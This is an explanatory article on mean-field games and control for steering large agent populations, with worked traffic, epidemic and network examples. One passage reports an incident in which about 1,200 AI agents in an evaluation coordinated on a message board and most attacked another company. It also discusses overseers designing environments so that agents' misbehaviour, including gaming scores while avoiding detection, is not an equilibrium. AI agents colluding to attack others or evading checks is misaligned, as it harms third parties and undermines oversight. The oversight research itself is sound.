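# Steering large populations of interacting AI agents with mean-field control methods

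## The problem of steering a population one cannot watch agent by agent

Mean-field methods are mathematical techniques for predicting and steering very large populations of decision-makers. They track the share of the population in each situation, or taking each action, over time, instead of tracking each member. The idea comes from physics. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, list robot swarms, road traffic, power grids, epidemics and financial markets among the areas where researchers now use it. A newer use is overseeing AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out long tasks with little human help. A company can start thousands of these agents.

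A highway authority faces a version of this problem. It cannot watch every driver, so it counts cars, sets tolls and speed limits, puts up signs, and hopes these will be enough to steer the traffic as a whole.

An *agent* is any decision-maker in the population, such as a driver, a household with a battery, or an AI agent. Its *state* is the part of its present situation that affects what happens next, such as where the car is or how full the battery is. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action based on the state, and it may involve chance ("if the queue is long, leave the motorway with probability one half"). The *population distribution*, or *mean field*, is the share of agents in each state or taking each action at a given time, and it doesn't identify individual agents. The *overseer* is the party that wants to steer the population,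 also called a leader, principal, planner or mediator, depending on the field. Economists and engineers usually give agents rewards to maximise and mathematicians give them costs to minimise, but the two are equivalent.

### Why tracking everyone fails

If each agent has five possible actions, two agents can act in 25 different combinations. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts 3,125 combinations for five agents, 9,765,625 for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. With k actions and N agents the number is k^N, so a planner cannot store a table with one entry for every combination once the population reaches the size of a school class.

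Tracking pairs of agents instead of whole combinations reduces the work, but not enough. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and a hundred thousand form about five billion. For N agents, computing how each affects every other takes on the order of N² operations at each time step. Carmona and Laurière point out that if the agents affect one another only through a few averages, the work falls to the order of N, because the averages can be computed once and then used to compute each agent's response. Finding a good policy for the population takes more computation than simulating it, and how much more depends on how finely one describes the distribution.

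Physicists met the same difficulty with particles. In the model that Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, take as their starting point, every particle pushes on every other, and the push that a particle at position x feels is an average over all N of them:

(1/N) × [b(x, x₁) + b(x, x₂) + … + b(x, x_N)]

Here b(x, y) is the push that a particle at y exerts on one at x. Each term has weight 1/N, so any single neighbour has little effect, but the N terms together have a large one. When N is very large, one can replace the sum with the average of b(x, y) over the probability distribution of a typical particle's position. The N coupled equations then reduce to a single equation for one typical particle, whose motion depends on that distribution.

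The cloud consists of particles like the one under study, so the distribution that goes into the equation has to match the distribution that comes out of it. Physicists call the result the McKean–Vlasov equation. The theorems that justify replacing the other particles with a cloud are called *propagation of chaos* results. They show that as the population grows, any handful of particles behave more and more as if they were independent, linked only by the cloud they share.

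Unlike particles, agents make choices. A driver who expects a jam at five leaves at four, and if enough drivers do the same, the jam moves to four. The mathematics of mean-field games is largely about this added feedback loop, in which the population distribution and the agents' choices depend on each other.

### What the method assumes

Replacing everyone else with an average is legitimate only under conditions, and the founding models make four of them.

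The agents are alike. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (Laurière, 2025) calls this homogeneity, meaning that the same equations govern how every agent moves and define every agent's objective. Homogeneous agents can still act differently, as when two drivers with the same policy turn differently because one is at the bridge and the other is at home. Even at the start, Huang and colleagues allowed for several classes of agents, with the agents alike within each class.

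The agents also interact only through the distribution, a property that Laurière calls anonymity, so no agent has a particular friend, rival or boss. Since they are alike as well, they are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two leaves the population's statistics unchanged. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, but if it does not matter who does what, only the number taking each action matters, which leaves 1,001 possibilities. In the limit of a very large population, the description reduces to five shares that add up to one, whether there are ten thousand agents or ten million.

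A mean-field model assumes that each agent is negligible. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) states the strict form of this condition, which is that the path of the population distribution does not change at all if one agent changes its policy. This is exactly true only for an infinite population. Among a thousand drivers, one driver changing roads shifts the share on a road by a tenth of a percentage point, which the model treats as zero.

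Finally, the randomness affecting one agent is independent of the randomness affecting another. If 100 agents each toss their own coin to choose between two actions, the share choosing the first will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%. With 10,000 agents, the typical gap is half a point. This *independent noise* averages out, which is why the distribution is predictable even though no individual is. If all 10,000 agents instead act on a single toss, the share is either 0% or 100%, and adding more agents doesn't make it more predictable. Randomness that affects many agents at once is called *common noise*. The theory can include it, but the mean field itself then becomes random.

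None of the four can safely be assumed for AI agents, which may take orders from one another or be copies of one model with the same blind spots. For populations that do not fit, Carmona and Laurière mention alternatives to the mean-field approach. These methods keep each agent's identity and reduce computation by using the fact that most agents interact with only a few others.

### The two-road example

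The smallest useful example has a large population travelling once from the same start to the same destination by one of two roads. On the short, narrow road, the travel time is m, the share of the population using it, so it rises from 0 when the road is empty to 1 when everyone takes it. The long, wide road always has a travel time of 1. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) traces the example to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 was probably the first to notice that drivers who each choose their own best route can produce a poor result for the group.

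Here a single number, m, describes the whole population distribution. Suppose m is 0.8. The narrow road then costs 0.8 and the wide one costs 1, so any driver on the wide road would save 0.2 by switching. At m = 0.99, a driver would still save 0.01. The incentive vanishes only when everybody is on the narrow road, because both roads then cost 1. This is the *equilibrium*, a population distribution from which no single agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

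Now let a planner assign the drivers. A share m pays m each and the remaining 1 − m pay 1 each, so the average cost is

m × m + (1 − m) × 1 = m² − m + 1.

The slope of this expression is 2m − 1, which is zero at m = ½, where the average cost is 0.75. This is the *social optimum*, the behaviour with the lowest average cost. Half the drivers have a cost of 0.5 and the other half a cost of 1, so compared with the equilibrium, half the drivers halve their cost and nobody is worse off. Garrido-Merchán uses the same arithmetic to distinguish the field's two basic models. In a *mean-field game*, each agent does the best for itself against a distribution that all the agents together produce, whereas in *mean-field control*, one planner chooses the policy that every agent follows.

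The half-and-half split does not last if drivers are free to choose. Suppose there are a thousand drivers. When 500 are on the narrow road, one more driver who joins them saves about 0.5 but adds 0.001 to the cost of each of the 500, so the total cost stays roughly the same. When 800 are already there, she saves only 0.2 and adds 0.8 to the others' combined cost. She still joins, because the 0.8 falls on other people in amounts too small for any of them to notice. Agents can therefore do considerable damage together even when each one's effect is negligible.

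The ratio of the two averages, 1 to 0.75 or 4/3, is the *price of anarchy*, the factor by which selfish choice raises the average travel time. *When is selfish routing bad?* reports a 2002 result by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos that this ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic. Two roads are enough to reach that limit. If travel times rise more steeply, the ratio has no fixed upper limit.

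Encouragingly, an overseer needs little information to check whether the population has reached the optimum. The drivers are exchangeable, so any half of them can take the narrow road, and a counter there is enough to tell whether the number is right.

### Two beginnings in the mid-2000s

Pigou's drivers choose once, and games in which a continuum of players each make one choice had a long literature going back to the game theorist Robert Aumann. In 1988 the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal published a theory of large populations whose members act repeatedly. There was still no counterpart for differential games, in which each player steers a state that moves continuously through time.

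*A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) recounts that two groups developed the theory of mean field games independently at about the same time. The French mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the name around 2005. Their survey, *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007), explains that they chose it by analogy with statistical mechanics, and its three worked examples come from economics and finance. The engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines had in mind problems such as the power levels of wireless devices, and they used the term *Nash certainty equivalence principle*. Each agent treats the behaviour of the population as a known signal and works out its best response. The solution is consistent if all the agents' best responses together reproduce that signal.

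Both groups were trying to remove an impossible information requirement. Huang and colleagues observe that in the standard analysis of a game with many players, each agent would need to know the state of every other. Under their scheme, an agent needs to know its own state and some statistics about the population. Cardaliaguet notes that collecting detailed information about all the other players is unrealistic but also useless, since a player needs to know only the distribution.

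### Shaping the agents or shaping what surrounds them

The founders asked what an agent has to know about the others. An overseer has to ask what someone outside the population must know to steer it, and answering the first question does not necessarily answer the second. In the two-road equilibrium, every driver makes the best choice for themselves knowing only m, yet total travel time is still a third higher than it needs to be.

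The question is becoming practical with AI agents. No human staff has enough hours to read everything that thousands of agents do, and the operator of a marketplace or platform may have no access to the inner workings of other companies' agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated on an improvised message board, and more than half of them attacked another company. After this incident, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) set out two places where an overseer could intervene.

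One option is to work on the agent itself. Developers can train it differently, specify its objective more carefully, test its dispositions and try to ensure that it refuses what it should. Graber considers this work necessary but hard to do at scale, because it requires the overseer to know, or reliably control, what the agent will want. This is even harder in a population, because what the agents do together may not resemble anything a developer trained any one of them to do.

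The other place to intervene is the game the agents are playing, and as Graber says, "One has to know what they are playing." The overseer treats the agents' characteristics as partly unknown and tries to arrange their environment so that the feared outcome is not an equilibrium. The overseer can adjust what earns a score, what becomes public, what agents can observe and what each stands to gain if others join in. The ideal result is a condition on the environment under which no agent misbehaves, whatever its private parameters.

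Both approaches work on the two roads, up to a point. If every driver were disposed to toss a fair coin, the population would split in half without an overseer. If a fifth of the drivers are selfish instead, they all take the narrow road, m rises to 0.6, and the average cost rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. If half are selfish, the cost is about 0.81. Good dispositions in most of a population can therefore help a lot even when the rest are bad, at least where the harm grows gradually with the number of offenders. They would help much less where a few offenders are enough to do the damage.

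An overseer who works on the environment can use rules, prices and messages that apply to every agent alike, but not all of them will change what agents do. Announcing that an even split between the two roads would be better for the population doesn't change drivers' choices by itself, because the narrow road is still faster as long as anyone stays off it. A toll on the narrow road changes each driver's incentive, and collecting it requires a gate but no record of who passed through.

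An authority that does not track individual drivers still has to know how the cost of the narrow road depends on its traffic. If the cost were m² instead of m, the best share of drivers on that road would be about 0.58, and an overseer aiming for a half would be aiming for the wrong share. An overseer can also do without knowing each agent's character only if it is right about the motive they share. A toll, for example, does not influence a driver who does not mind paying. Graber's own model leaves open how strongly the agents weigh the collective benefit and how exposed they are to detection, but it assumes that they want a passing score.

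## Mean-field games: how a large self-interested population settles

Drivers on the two roads choose once, so they respond only to the single number m. In most populations that an overseer might want to steer, agents act repeatedly, and what an agent does now affects what it can do later. Each agent then has to forecast the population's behavior over time, and the forecast has to match how the population behaves when all the agents respond to it.

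### The definition

Take one typical agent, the *representative agent*, with state X at time t. In the continuous-time version that Laurière sets out, the state moves according to

dX = b(X, a, m) dt + σ dW.

Over a short time dt, the state drifts by b × dt, where b depends on the present state, the action a and the population distribution m at that moment. The last term is independent noise of strength σ, a continuous random walk that differs from agent to agent. The agent chooses its actions to minimise its expected total cost up to a final time T:

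J = E[ ∫ f(X, a, m) dt + g(X_T, m_T) ].

Here f is the cost per unit of time, and g is a cost that depends on where the agent and the population end up.

The *flow* is the path that the distribution takes from time 0 to T. If an agent takes a forecast of the flow as given, finding the best policy is an ordinary problem for a single decision-maker, and the solution is the *best response* to that flow. An equilibrium is a policy and a flow such that the policy is a best response to the flow (optimality) and the flow is the one that the population produces when every agent follows the policy (consistency).

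The optimality condition treats the flow as fixed when one agent changes its strategy, because a single agent has a negligible effect on it. The population's *exploitability* is the most an agent could reduce its cost by switching alone, and it is zero at an equilibrium. At the social optimum, half the drivers take each road and the average cost is 0.75. A driver who always takes the narrow road has a cost of 0.5, so the exploitability is 0.25.

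### One equation backward, one forward

The simplest continuous case has agents moving along a line. Each chooses its own velocity, pays half the square of its speed, and pays F(x, m) for being at x when the distribution is m. Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost still ahead of an agent that is at x at time t, and let ν = σ²/2. An equilibrium then solves two equations together:

−∂u/∂t − ν ∂²u/∂x² + ½(∂u/∂x)² = F(x, m), with u(T, x) = g(x, m_T)

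∂m/∂t − ν ∂²m/∂x² − ∂/∂x (m ∂u/∂x) = 0, with m(0, x) equal to the starting distribution.

The equation for u is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*. The cost of each final position follows directly from g, so the calculation starts at T and works backward, finding at each moment the best trade-off between the cost of moving now and the cost incurred later. The best choice is to move downhill on u, with velocity −∂u/∂x. The equation for m is the *Fokker–Planck equation*. It starts from the initial distribution and works forward, moving the crowd at that velocity while the noise spreads it out.

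Neither equation can be solved first, since u depends on where the crowd will be and m depends on where agents want to go. Laurière considers this coupling central to the theory's difficulty. It remains even in his simplest example, where drifts are linear and costs are quadratic. In that case u is quadratic in x, and the two equations above reduce to ordinary differential equations. The coefficient of x² does not depend on the population, so it can be found separately. But the equation for the population's mean runs forward from the initial time, the equation for the coefficient of x runs backward from the final time, and each depends on the other's solution.

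Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give the version with finitely many states, actions and time steps, which is also the easiest to program. In terms of costs c rather than their rewards, it reads

V_t(s) = min over a of [ c_t(s, a, m_t) + Σ P_t(s′ | s, a, m_t) V_{t+1}(s′) ]

m_{t+1}(s′) = Σ m_t(s) π_t(a | s) P_t(s′ | s, a, m_t).

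V_t(s) is the lowest remaining cost for an agent in state s, P_t is the probability of moving to state s′, and π_t(a | s) is the probability that the policy selects action a in state s. The first line sums over next states, and the second sums over present states and actions.

One of their examples is an epidemic in which agents are susceptible or infected. Suppose that distancing carries a penalty of 0.2 per step, being infected carries a penalty of 1 per step, and a susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8 times the infected share. With one step left, socialising has an expected penalty of 0.8 times that share, so a susceptible agent should distance when more than a quarter of the population is infected. With ten steps left, the current share is not enough to decide, because the agent also has to forecast the share at each later step, which depends on how careful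 everyone else will be. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* gives an example in which two populations currently look the same, but the same action in the same state has a different value because the populations later diverge.

### A fixed point by hand

A one-shot example is enough to see how the two conditions meet. Each agent has a preferred position x, and the average of x over the population is 10. It chooses a position a to minimise

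(a − x)² + (a − 0.5z)²,

where z is the population's average choice. The agent wants to be near its own x and also near half the average. The best response is the midpoint of the two, a = (x + 0.5z)/2, and averaging this over the population gives 5 + 0.25z.

If everyone expects z to be 10, the average choice is 7.5. If they then expect 7.5, the average is 6.875, and if they expect 6.875, it is 6.72. The guesses settle at 6.67, the solution of z = 5 + 0.25z. At that point an agent with x = 14 chooses 8.67, an agent with x = 6 chooses 4.67, and the average choice matches the forecast. The guesses converge because an error of 1 in the forecast changes the average choice by only 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the error. A map that shrinks every gap in this way is called a *contraction*. Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated substitution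 converges to it from any start.

If agents instead try to outdo the crowd, with 3z replacing 0.5z, the average response becomes 5 + 1.5z, and the guesses run 10, 20, 35, 57.5 and onward without limit. There is still an equilibrium at z = −10, but a guess's distance from it grows by half in each round. If positions can only lie between −20 and 20 and every x is close to 10, the guesses stop at 20, with every agent at that limit. Both 20 and −20 are then equilibria too. A population that starts by expecting −9 ends at 20, and one that starts by expecting −11 ends at −20.

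Strong imitation does not always have this effect. If the second term is w(a − z)², so that agents want to match the average rather than exceed it, an error of 1 in the guess changes the response by w/(1 + w), which is below 1 for any weight w. The guesses still converge, though more slowly as w grows. They fail to converge when agents respond to a change in the average by more than the change itself.

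### When there is only one equilibrium

Whether an equilibrium exists is the easier question. Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states, actions and steps has at least one equilibrium if costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the population distribution. Agents may have to randomise their actions in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover games with positions on an unbounded line, which may have no equilibrium. For example, replacing 0.5z with 2z makes the average response z + 5, which never equals z.

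For uniqueness, the standard tool is the *Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition*. In its strict form, it requires that for any two different distributions m and m′,

Σ [F(x, m) − F(x, m′)] × [m(x) − m′(x)] > 0,

where the sum runs over all states, and that the population does not affect how agents move between states. In words, when the population shifts, the places that gain agents become more costly on balance. Congestion has this property. On the two roads, with m now the share on the narrow road, the sum is (m − m′)², which is positive whenever the shares differ.

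This condition allows only one equilibrium flow. Suppose there were two. Agents in either equilibrium would not gain by switching to the other's policy, which gives one inequality for each equilibrium. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum above, totalled over time, is zero or negative, which contradicts the condition.

The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the example with 0.5z, the corresponding sum is −(z − z′)², so the condition fails, yet the equilibrium is unique. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) compares the condition with three others that can guarantee uniqueness and shows that none of the four implies another. *New Uniqueness Results For A Mean Field Game Of Controls* (2024) uses one of these to prove uniqueness in games from the earlier literature that are not Lasry–Lions monotone. Graber and Mészáros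 note that the equilibrium tends to be unique under almost any assumptions if the horizon is short enough, and the known failures concern longer horizons. They also point to games without noise in which a weaker form of the Lasry–Lions condition, which allows the sum to be zero, does not ensure uniqueness. This weaker form typically determines the value each agent achieves, but agents with two equally good routes may still split between them in different ways.

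### When there are several

Agents that gain from doing what others do break the Lasry–Lions condition, and the game can then have more than one equilibrium. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test problems for mean-field algorithms, includes two games that differ in this respect. In one, agents on a row of seven positions want to be near a bar in the middle but dislike crowds, and the game is monotone. In the other, there are two equally good bars and agents like crowds. If the preference for crowds is strong enough relative to the penalties for distance and movement, this game has exactly two stationary equilibria (ones in which the distribution no longer changes), one with everyone at the first bar and one with everyone at the second. Under the Lasry–Lions condition, a game has at most one stationary equilibrium, as *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games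 via Lyapunov Methods* (2026) proves for a continuous-time model.

How strong the taste for company has to be depends on how predictably agents respond to it. Guo and Laurière work through a case with two actions, in which an action's reward is β times the share already taking it, and choices are partly random, with a "temperature" τ that sets the amount of randomness. The *response function*, which gives an agent's chance of taking an action when a share p is already taking it, is then

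1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)/τ)).

Its slope at an even split is β/(2τ). If β = τ, the slope is 0.5, and a population at 51% returns to 50%. If β = 3τ, the slope is 1.5. The share rises from 51% to 51.5%, 52.2% and 53.4%, and eventually settles at about 93%. A population that starts at 49% settles at about 7%.

An overseer who knows every agent's costs exactly still cannot predict whether the share will be 93% or 7% without knowing where the population started. Near the even split, a nudge of two percentage points determines which outcome occurs.

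### Finding an equilibrium by computer

The method used by hand above is *repeated best response*. Starting from a guessed flow, each round computes the best policy against the current flow, then the flow that policy produces. If the map from one flow to the next is a contraction, this converges quickly to the only equilibrium. Magnino and colleagues point out that no interesting game with finitely many states and actions meets this requirement, because the best response jumps from one action to another when the two are nearly tied.

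Suppose the travel times on two roads are m and 1 − m, where m is the share of agents on the first. The equilibrium is an even split. If agents expect 60% to take the first road, they all do best to take the second. If they then expect everyone to take the second, they all do best to take the first, and their expectations for the first road alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

*Damping* means moving only part of the way towards the new answer. In the position example with −3z, agents want to be far from the crowd, on the other side. The average response is 5 − 1.5z, and without damping the guesses 10, −10, 20, −25 swing more and more widely around the equilibrium at 2. Moving halfway each time gives 10, 0, 2.5, 1.88, which soon settles at 2. Guo and Laurière prove that a small enough step works whenever the gap between a guess and the response to it grows steadily with the guess. Damping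 cannot help with the +3z version or with the herding example at β = 3τ. In both, the response overshoots in the same direction as the error, so even a small step leads away from the fixed point.

*Fictitious play* computes the best response to the average of all past flows. On the two equal roads, counting the initial 60% as the first observation, the average share on one road runs 60%, 30%, 53%, 40%, 52%, 43%, 51% and approaches an even split. Each best response still sends everyone down one road, so the responses never settle, and the solution is the average. The Lasry–Lions condition guarantees convergence for a continuous-time version of the method. Convergence results also exist for *potential games*, in which every agent's incentives are the slopes of one common function.

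*Online mirror descent* avoids computing a best response. It evaluates each action under the current policy, adds the result to that action's running total, and shifts probability smoothly towards the actions with the best totals. On the equal roads, with a moderate step size, the share on the first road goes from 60% to 45%, 47.5% and then 48.7%. With a step ten times larger, it goes from 60% to 12%, 99.6% and then 1.3%, and keeps swinging. The proofs again rely on monotonicity and mostly concern continuous time, so in practice the step size has to be chosen with care.

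No method is known to solve mean-field games quickly unless they have special structure. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that solving them is PPAD-complete, the same class of hard problems as finding an equilibrium among a handful of players with arbitrary payoffs, even if costs are linear in the population distribution and the population does not affect how agents move. For games with several equilibria, Guo and Laurière recast the search as minimising a function that is zero exactly at the equilibria. Under smoothness conditions, a search that starts close enough to an isolated equilibrium converges to it. Searching from many starting points can therefore reveal several equilibria, a list that an overseer worried about one particular outcome would need.

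### How large is large enough

All of this describes an infinite population, but it is also useful for a real one, because if N agents all use the equilibrium policy of the infinite game, no agent can gain much by deviating. Yardim and colleagues show that the possible gain, one measure of the *finite-population error*, is of order 1/√N if costs and transitions vary smoothly enough with the population distribution. Before multiplying by a constant that depends on the game, that is 0.32 for ten agents, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Garrido-Merchán warns that the bound guarantees nothing for two to 25 agents, the range in which many experiments take place.

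The rate arises because independent noise averages out. If every driver chooses between the two equal roads by tossing a coin, the chance imbalance typically makes the roads' costs differ by about 0.1 with 100 drivers and 0.01 with 10,000. A driver who could see the actual count before choosing would save roughly that much.

The guarantee that Guo and Laurière state covers only deviations to policies based on the time and the agent's own state, so it does not cover a driver who watches the counter. It also shows only that an equilibrium of the infinite game is nearly an equilibrium of the finite one. The converse can fail, because in some games a finite population has equilibria that do not approach any equilibrium of the infinite game as N grows.

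A long horizon can cause more error than a small population. The constant in front of 1/√N depends on the number of steps H and on how much a small gap between two population distributions can widen in one step. If gaps widen, the bound of Yardim and colleagues grows exponentially with H, and their six-state example shows that the error can actually grow this fast. Agents begin half on the left and half on the right. Every second step, they move at random to one side or the other, with odds that depend very steeply on which side is fuller. In the infinite game the population stays evenly split forever, and the only equilibrium policy is to choose between the two available actions at random. In a finite population, the first draw leaves a small imbalance, which then grows about fivefold every two steps. With 10,000 agents, an initial gap of 0.01 becomes 0.05, then 0.25, and soon everyone is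 on the same side. With a million agents, this happens only about three steps later.

Once the population has collapsed to one side, each agent following the equilibrium policy earns a fixed amount less per step than it would with the best alternative. To prevent this, N must be at least of order 2^H, which is about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40. In related games without a final time, where each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the lower bound on the error is about 0.5 for 100 agents and 0.25 for 10,000, again ignoring constant factors.

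This kind of collapse requires the crowd to affect how agents move between states, as it does in an epidemic or when a traffic jam holds cars in place. If the crowd affects only costs, gaps between distributions do not widen, and the error grows with the cube of H instead of exponentially. A failed mean-field forecast also does not necessarily mean that the population cannot settle. Yardim and colleagues point out that in the six-state game, a different policy leaves each agent with little to gain per step from deviating when the horizon is long, but solving the infinite game does not reveal that policy.

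## Mean-field control: what a planner would choose for everyone

Mean-field control describes the best outcome that self-interested agents could have reached. The planner minimises the population's average cost by choosing one policy for everyone, taking into account that the distribution will change with the policy.

### The cost that falls on others

Let J(π, m) be the expected cost of one agent that follows policy π while the population follows the flow m, and let m^π be the flow that results when everyone follows π. A policy π is an equilibrium of the game if, for every alternative π′,

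J(π, m^π) ≤ J(π′, m^π).

It solves the control problem if, for every alternative π′,

J(π, m^π) ≤ J(π′, m^π′).

The only difference is the last superscript. In the game, an agent considers changing its own policy while the distribution stays fixed, whereas in control the planner changes everyone's policy at once, so the distribution moves too.

On the two roads, let c(m) be the travel time on the narrow road when a share m uses it. The average cost is m × c(m) + (1 − m), and its slope is

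c(m) − 1 + m × c′(m).

A selfish driver considers only c(m) − 1, the difference between the two travel times. The extra term m × c′(m) is the *external cost*, the delay one more driver causes for the share m already on the road. With c(m) = m, the external cost is m, so the planner stops adding drivers when 2m = 1, at m = 1/2, while selfish drivers keep joining until m = 1.

The same calculation works with any number of states. If an agent at x pays F(x, m), then adding a few agents at x raises the population's total cost, per agent added, by

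F(x, m) + Σ m(y) × ∂F(y, m)/∂m(x),

where the sum runs over all states y. In the continuous model with one equation running backward and one forward, putting this expression in place of F, and making the same change to the final cost g, turns the equations for the equilibrium into equations for the optimum. The social optimum is therefore an equilibrium of a different game, in which each agent also pays for the harm it does. The converse needs more care, because a solution of the new equations may be only a local optimum unless the average cost is convex.

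The external cost can be negative. In the earlier example where each agent minimises (a − x)² + (a − 0.5z)² and the average x is 10, the equilibrium average is 6.67, but a planner would choose 8. An agent that moves up raises the average z slightly, which brings half the average closer to where most agents are. No agent counts this benefit to the others, so they all choose positions that are too low. If every x is 10, the average cost is 22.2 at the equilibrium and 20 at the optimum. If the second term is w(a − z)² instead, the external cost is zero, because a rise in the average helps the agents above it exactly as much as it hurts those below. The equilibrium and the optimum are therefore the same, even though the agents influence one another.

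When the population affects how agents move, the harm can take time to appear. In the earlier epidemic, suppose that nobody recovers. With one step left, the planner would have agents start distancing when a quarter of the population is infected, just as selfish agents do, because new cases have no time to infect anyone else. With two steps left, selfish agents start when about 13 to 14% are infected, but the planner would have them start just below 10%, because each new case can cause up to 0.8 further cases in the last step.

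### How much worse the equilibrium can be

The limit of 4/3 on the price of anarchy, for costs that rise in a straight line, takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that an agent at place j pays a_j m_j + b_j, where neither a_j nor b_j is negative. Let E be the average cost at the equilibrium m, and let O be the average cost at the optimum m*. Since no agent gains by moving, spreading the agents according to m* while keeping the equilibrium prices cannot make them better off:

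E ≤ Σ m*_j (a_j m_j + b_j) = O + Σ a_j m*_j (m_j − m*_j).

The product m*_j (m_j − m*_j) is at most m_j²/4, so the last sum cannot exceed E/4. Therefore E ≤ O + E/4, which gives E ≤ 4/3 × O.

The ratio soon exceeds this limit when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If travel time on the narrow road is m², the ratio is 1.63; with m⁴ it is 2.15, and with m¹⁰ it is 3.5. In the last case, selfish drivers all still take the narrow road, so its travel time is 1. The planner keeps only 21% of drivers off it, which cuts its travel time to 0.09.

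When agents benefit from making the same choice as others, the ratio depends on which equilibrium they reach. Suppose agents choose between an old message format with a fixed cost of 0.5 and a new one with a cost of 1 − 0.9m, where m is the share of agents using it. Everyone using the new format is an equilibrium and also the optimum, with a cost of 0.1. Everyone using the old format is also an equilibrium, but at five times the cost. Once an overseer gets more than 56% of the agents to switch, the rest will follow without further intervention, whereas drivers in the two-road example would drift back as soon as the overseer stopped intervening.

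These examples involve a single choice. For agents that act over time, the ratio depends on the model, and Laurière cites numerical calculations for linear-quadratic models and moving crowds.

### One decision process whose state is the distribution

For an ordinary decision-maker, the best action now depends only on the present state and on what can follow from it. A planner cannot treat the states of the population separately in this way, since what agents should do in one state depends on how many are in the others. The remedy is to treat the whole distribution as the state of a single decision process. At each step the planner observes m and selects a policy h, which gives the probability of each action in each individual state. The population then pays an average cost C(m, h) and moves to a new distribution Φ(m, h, ε), where ε is common noise. The lowest achievable cost V satisfies

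V(m) = min over h of [ C(m, h) + γ E V(Φ(m, h, ε)) ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs.

Carmona and Laurière prove, under continuity conditions, that each substitution of a guess for V into the right-hand side reduces the guess's error to at most γ times its previous size. V is therefore unique, and repeated substitution converges to it. This guarantee doesn't hold for a game, because the best response to a forecast can be further from equilibrium than the forecast was. Two policies may still tie for best, but the planner can then pick either one.

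Independent noise does not appear in the equation because it averages out. Without common noise, the planner can predict how the distribution will evolve and give agents a complete schedule in advance. Otherwise, somebody has to measure the distribution and adjust the policy as it changes.

The size of this problem does not depend on the number of agents. One of Carmona and Laurière's examples is a network of computers, each either defended or undefended and either infected or not. Thirty computers have about 10¹⁸ joint states, but only 5,456 distributions over the four individual states. A planner can use the same 5,456 distributions as a grid for a million computers, rounding each actual distribution to the nearest point. But the grid grows quickly with the number of individual states. With eleven states instead of four, a grid of the same fineness has about 848 million points.

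### Learning the policy by trial and error

A planner who does not know C and Φ can still find a good policy by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying policies in a simulator or in the world and recording the resulting costs. Mean-field Q-learning, the simplest version that Carmona and Laurière set out, keeps a table with one entry Q(m, h) for each pair of a grid distribution m and a policy h. Each entry estimates the total cost of using h now and acting optimally afterwards.

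In the computer network, the planner pays 0.3 for each defended machine and 0.5 for each infected one, averaged over the population. In each of the four states it can ask machines to switch their protection on or off, or leave them alone, so there are 16 policies and 87,296 entries. All entries start at zero. Each round takes one pair (m, h), runs the simulator for a single step, notes the cost, and rounds the resulting distribution to the nearest grid point m′. It then updates the entry:

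Q(m, h) ← (1 − η) Q(m, h) + η [ C(m, h) + γ × min over h′ of Q(m′, h′) ].

If 40% of the machines are defended and 20% infected, the cost is 0.22, so with a step size of η = ½ the first update changes the entry from 0 to 0.11. The step size falls as the pair is visited more often. After enough rounds, the planner looks up the current distribution and uses the policy with the lowest entry.

Carmona and Laurière prove that with high probability every entry ends up close to its true value, provided that costs and movements vary smoothly and the rounds keep returning to every pair. More rounds reduce the remaining error from learning, but only a finer grid reduces the error from rounding. In their test, three versions of the method all brought the network to the same steady state, though rounding made their paths differ slightly from the reference solution. The test was easy in one respect, because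 the discount factor was 0.25 per step, so a cost five steps ahead counted about a thousandth as much as a present one.

Neural networks avoid the grid, with one network proposing a policy for the current distribution and another estimating its cost. On the same problem, this method came closer to the reference solution than the table did, though the convergence proof does not cover it. Carmona and Laurière also used it to move agents along a row of eleven positions into a target distribution. The agents had to randomise their choices because the model has no independent noise, so agents that start in the same place and follow the same non-random policy always stay together. With randomisation, the population ended very close to the target, and slightly further from it when common noise pushed all the agents at once.

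A planner may have only a small population to learn from. In Carmona and Laurière's linear-quadratic model, the best action is −K × (own state − population average) − L × (population average), so the planner has to learn only K and L, and each agent needs to know only its own state and the average. The planner learns K and L by changing them slightly at random and measuring how the cost changes. Late in an 800-update run, policies learned from two simulated agents had a cost 0.22% above the optimum. With 100 agents, the cost was 0.06% above it, about the same as with a simulator of the infinite population. Two agents are enough partly because the best K and L in this example are the same for every population of two or more, which is not true in general.

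### Keeping the distribution within limits

Minimizing average cost can still produce an unacceptable distribution of agents. For instance, a taxi fleet that goes wherever demand is highest may abandon the suburbs. A planner could add a penalty for crowding, but would have to find the right size for it by experiment. In *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2023) instead require that h(m) ≥ C at every step, where m is the distribution, h measures some property of it, such as how evenly it is spread, and C is the lowest acceptable value.

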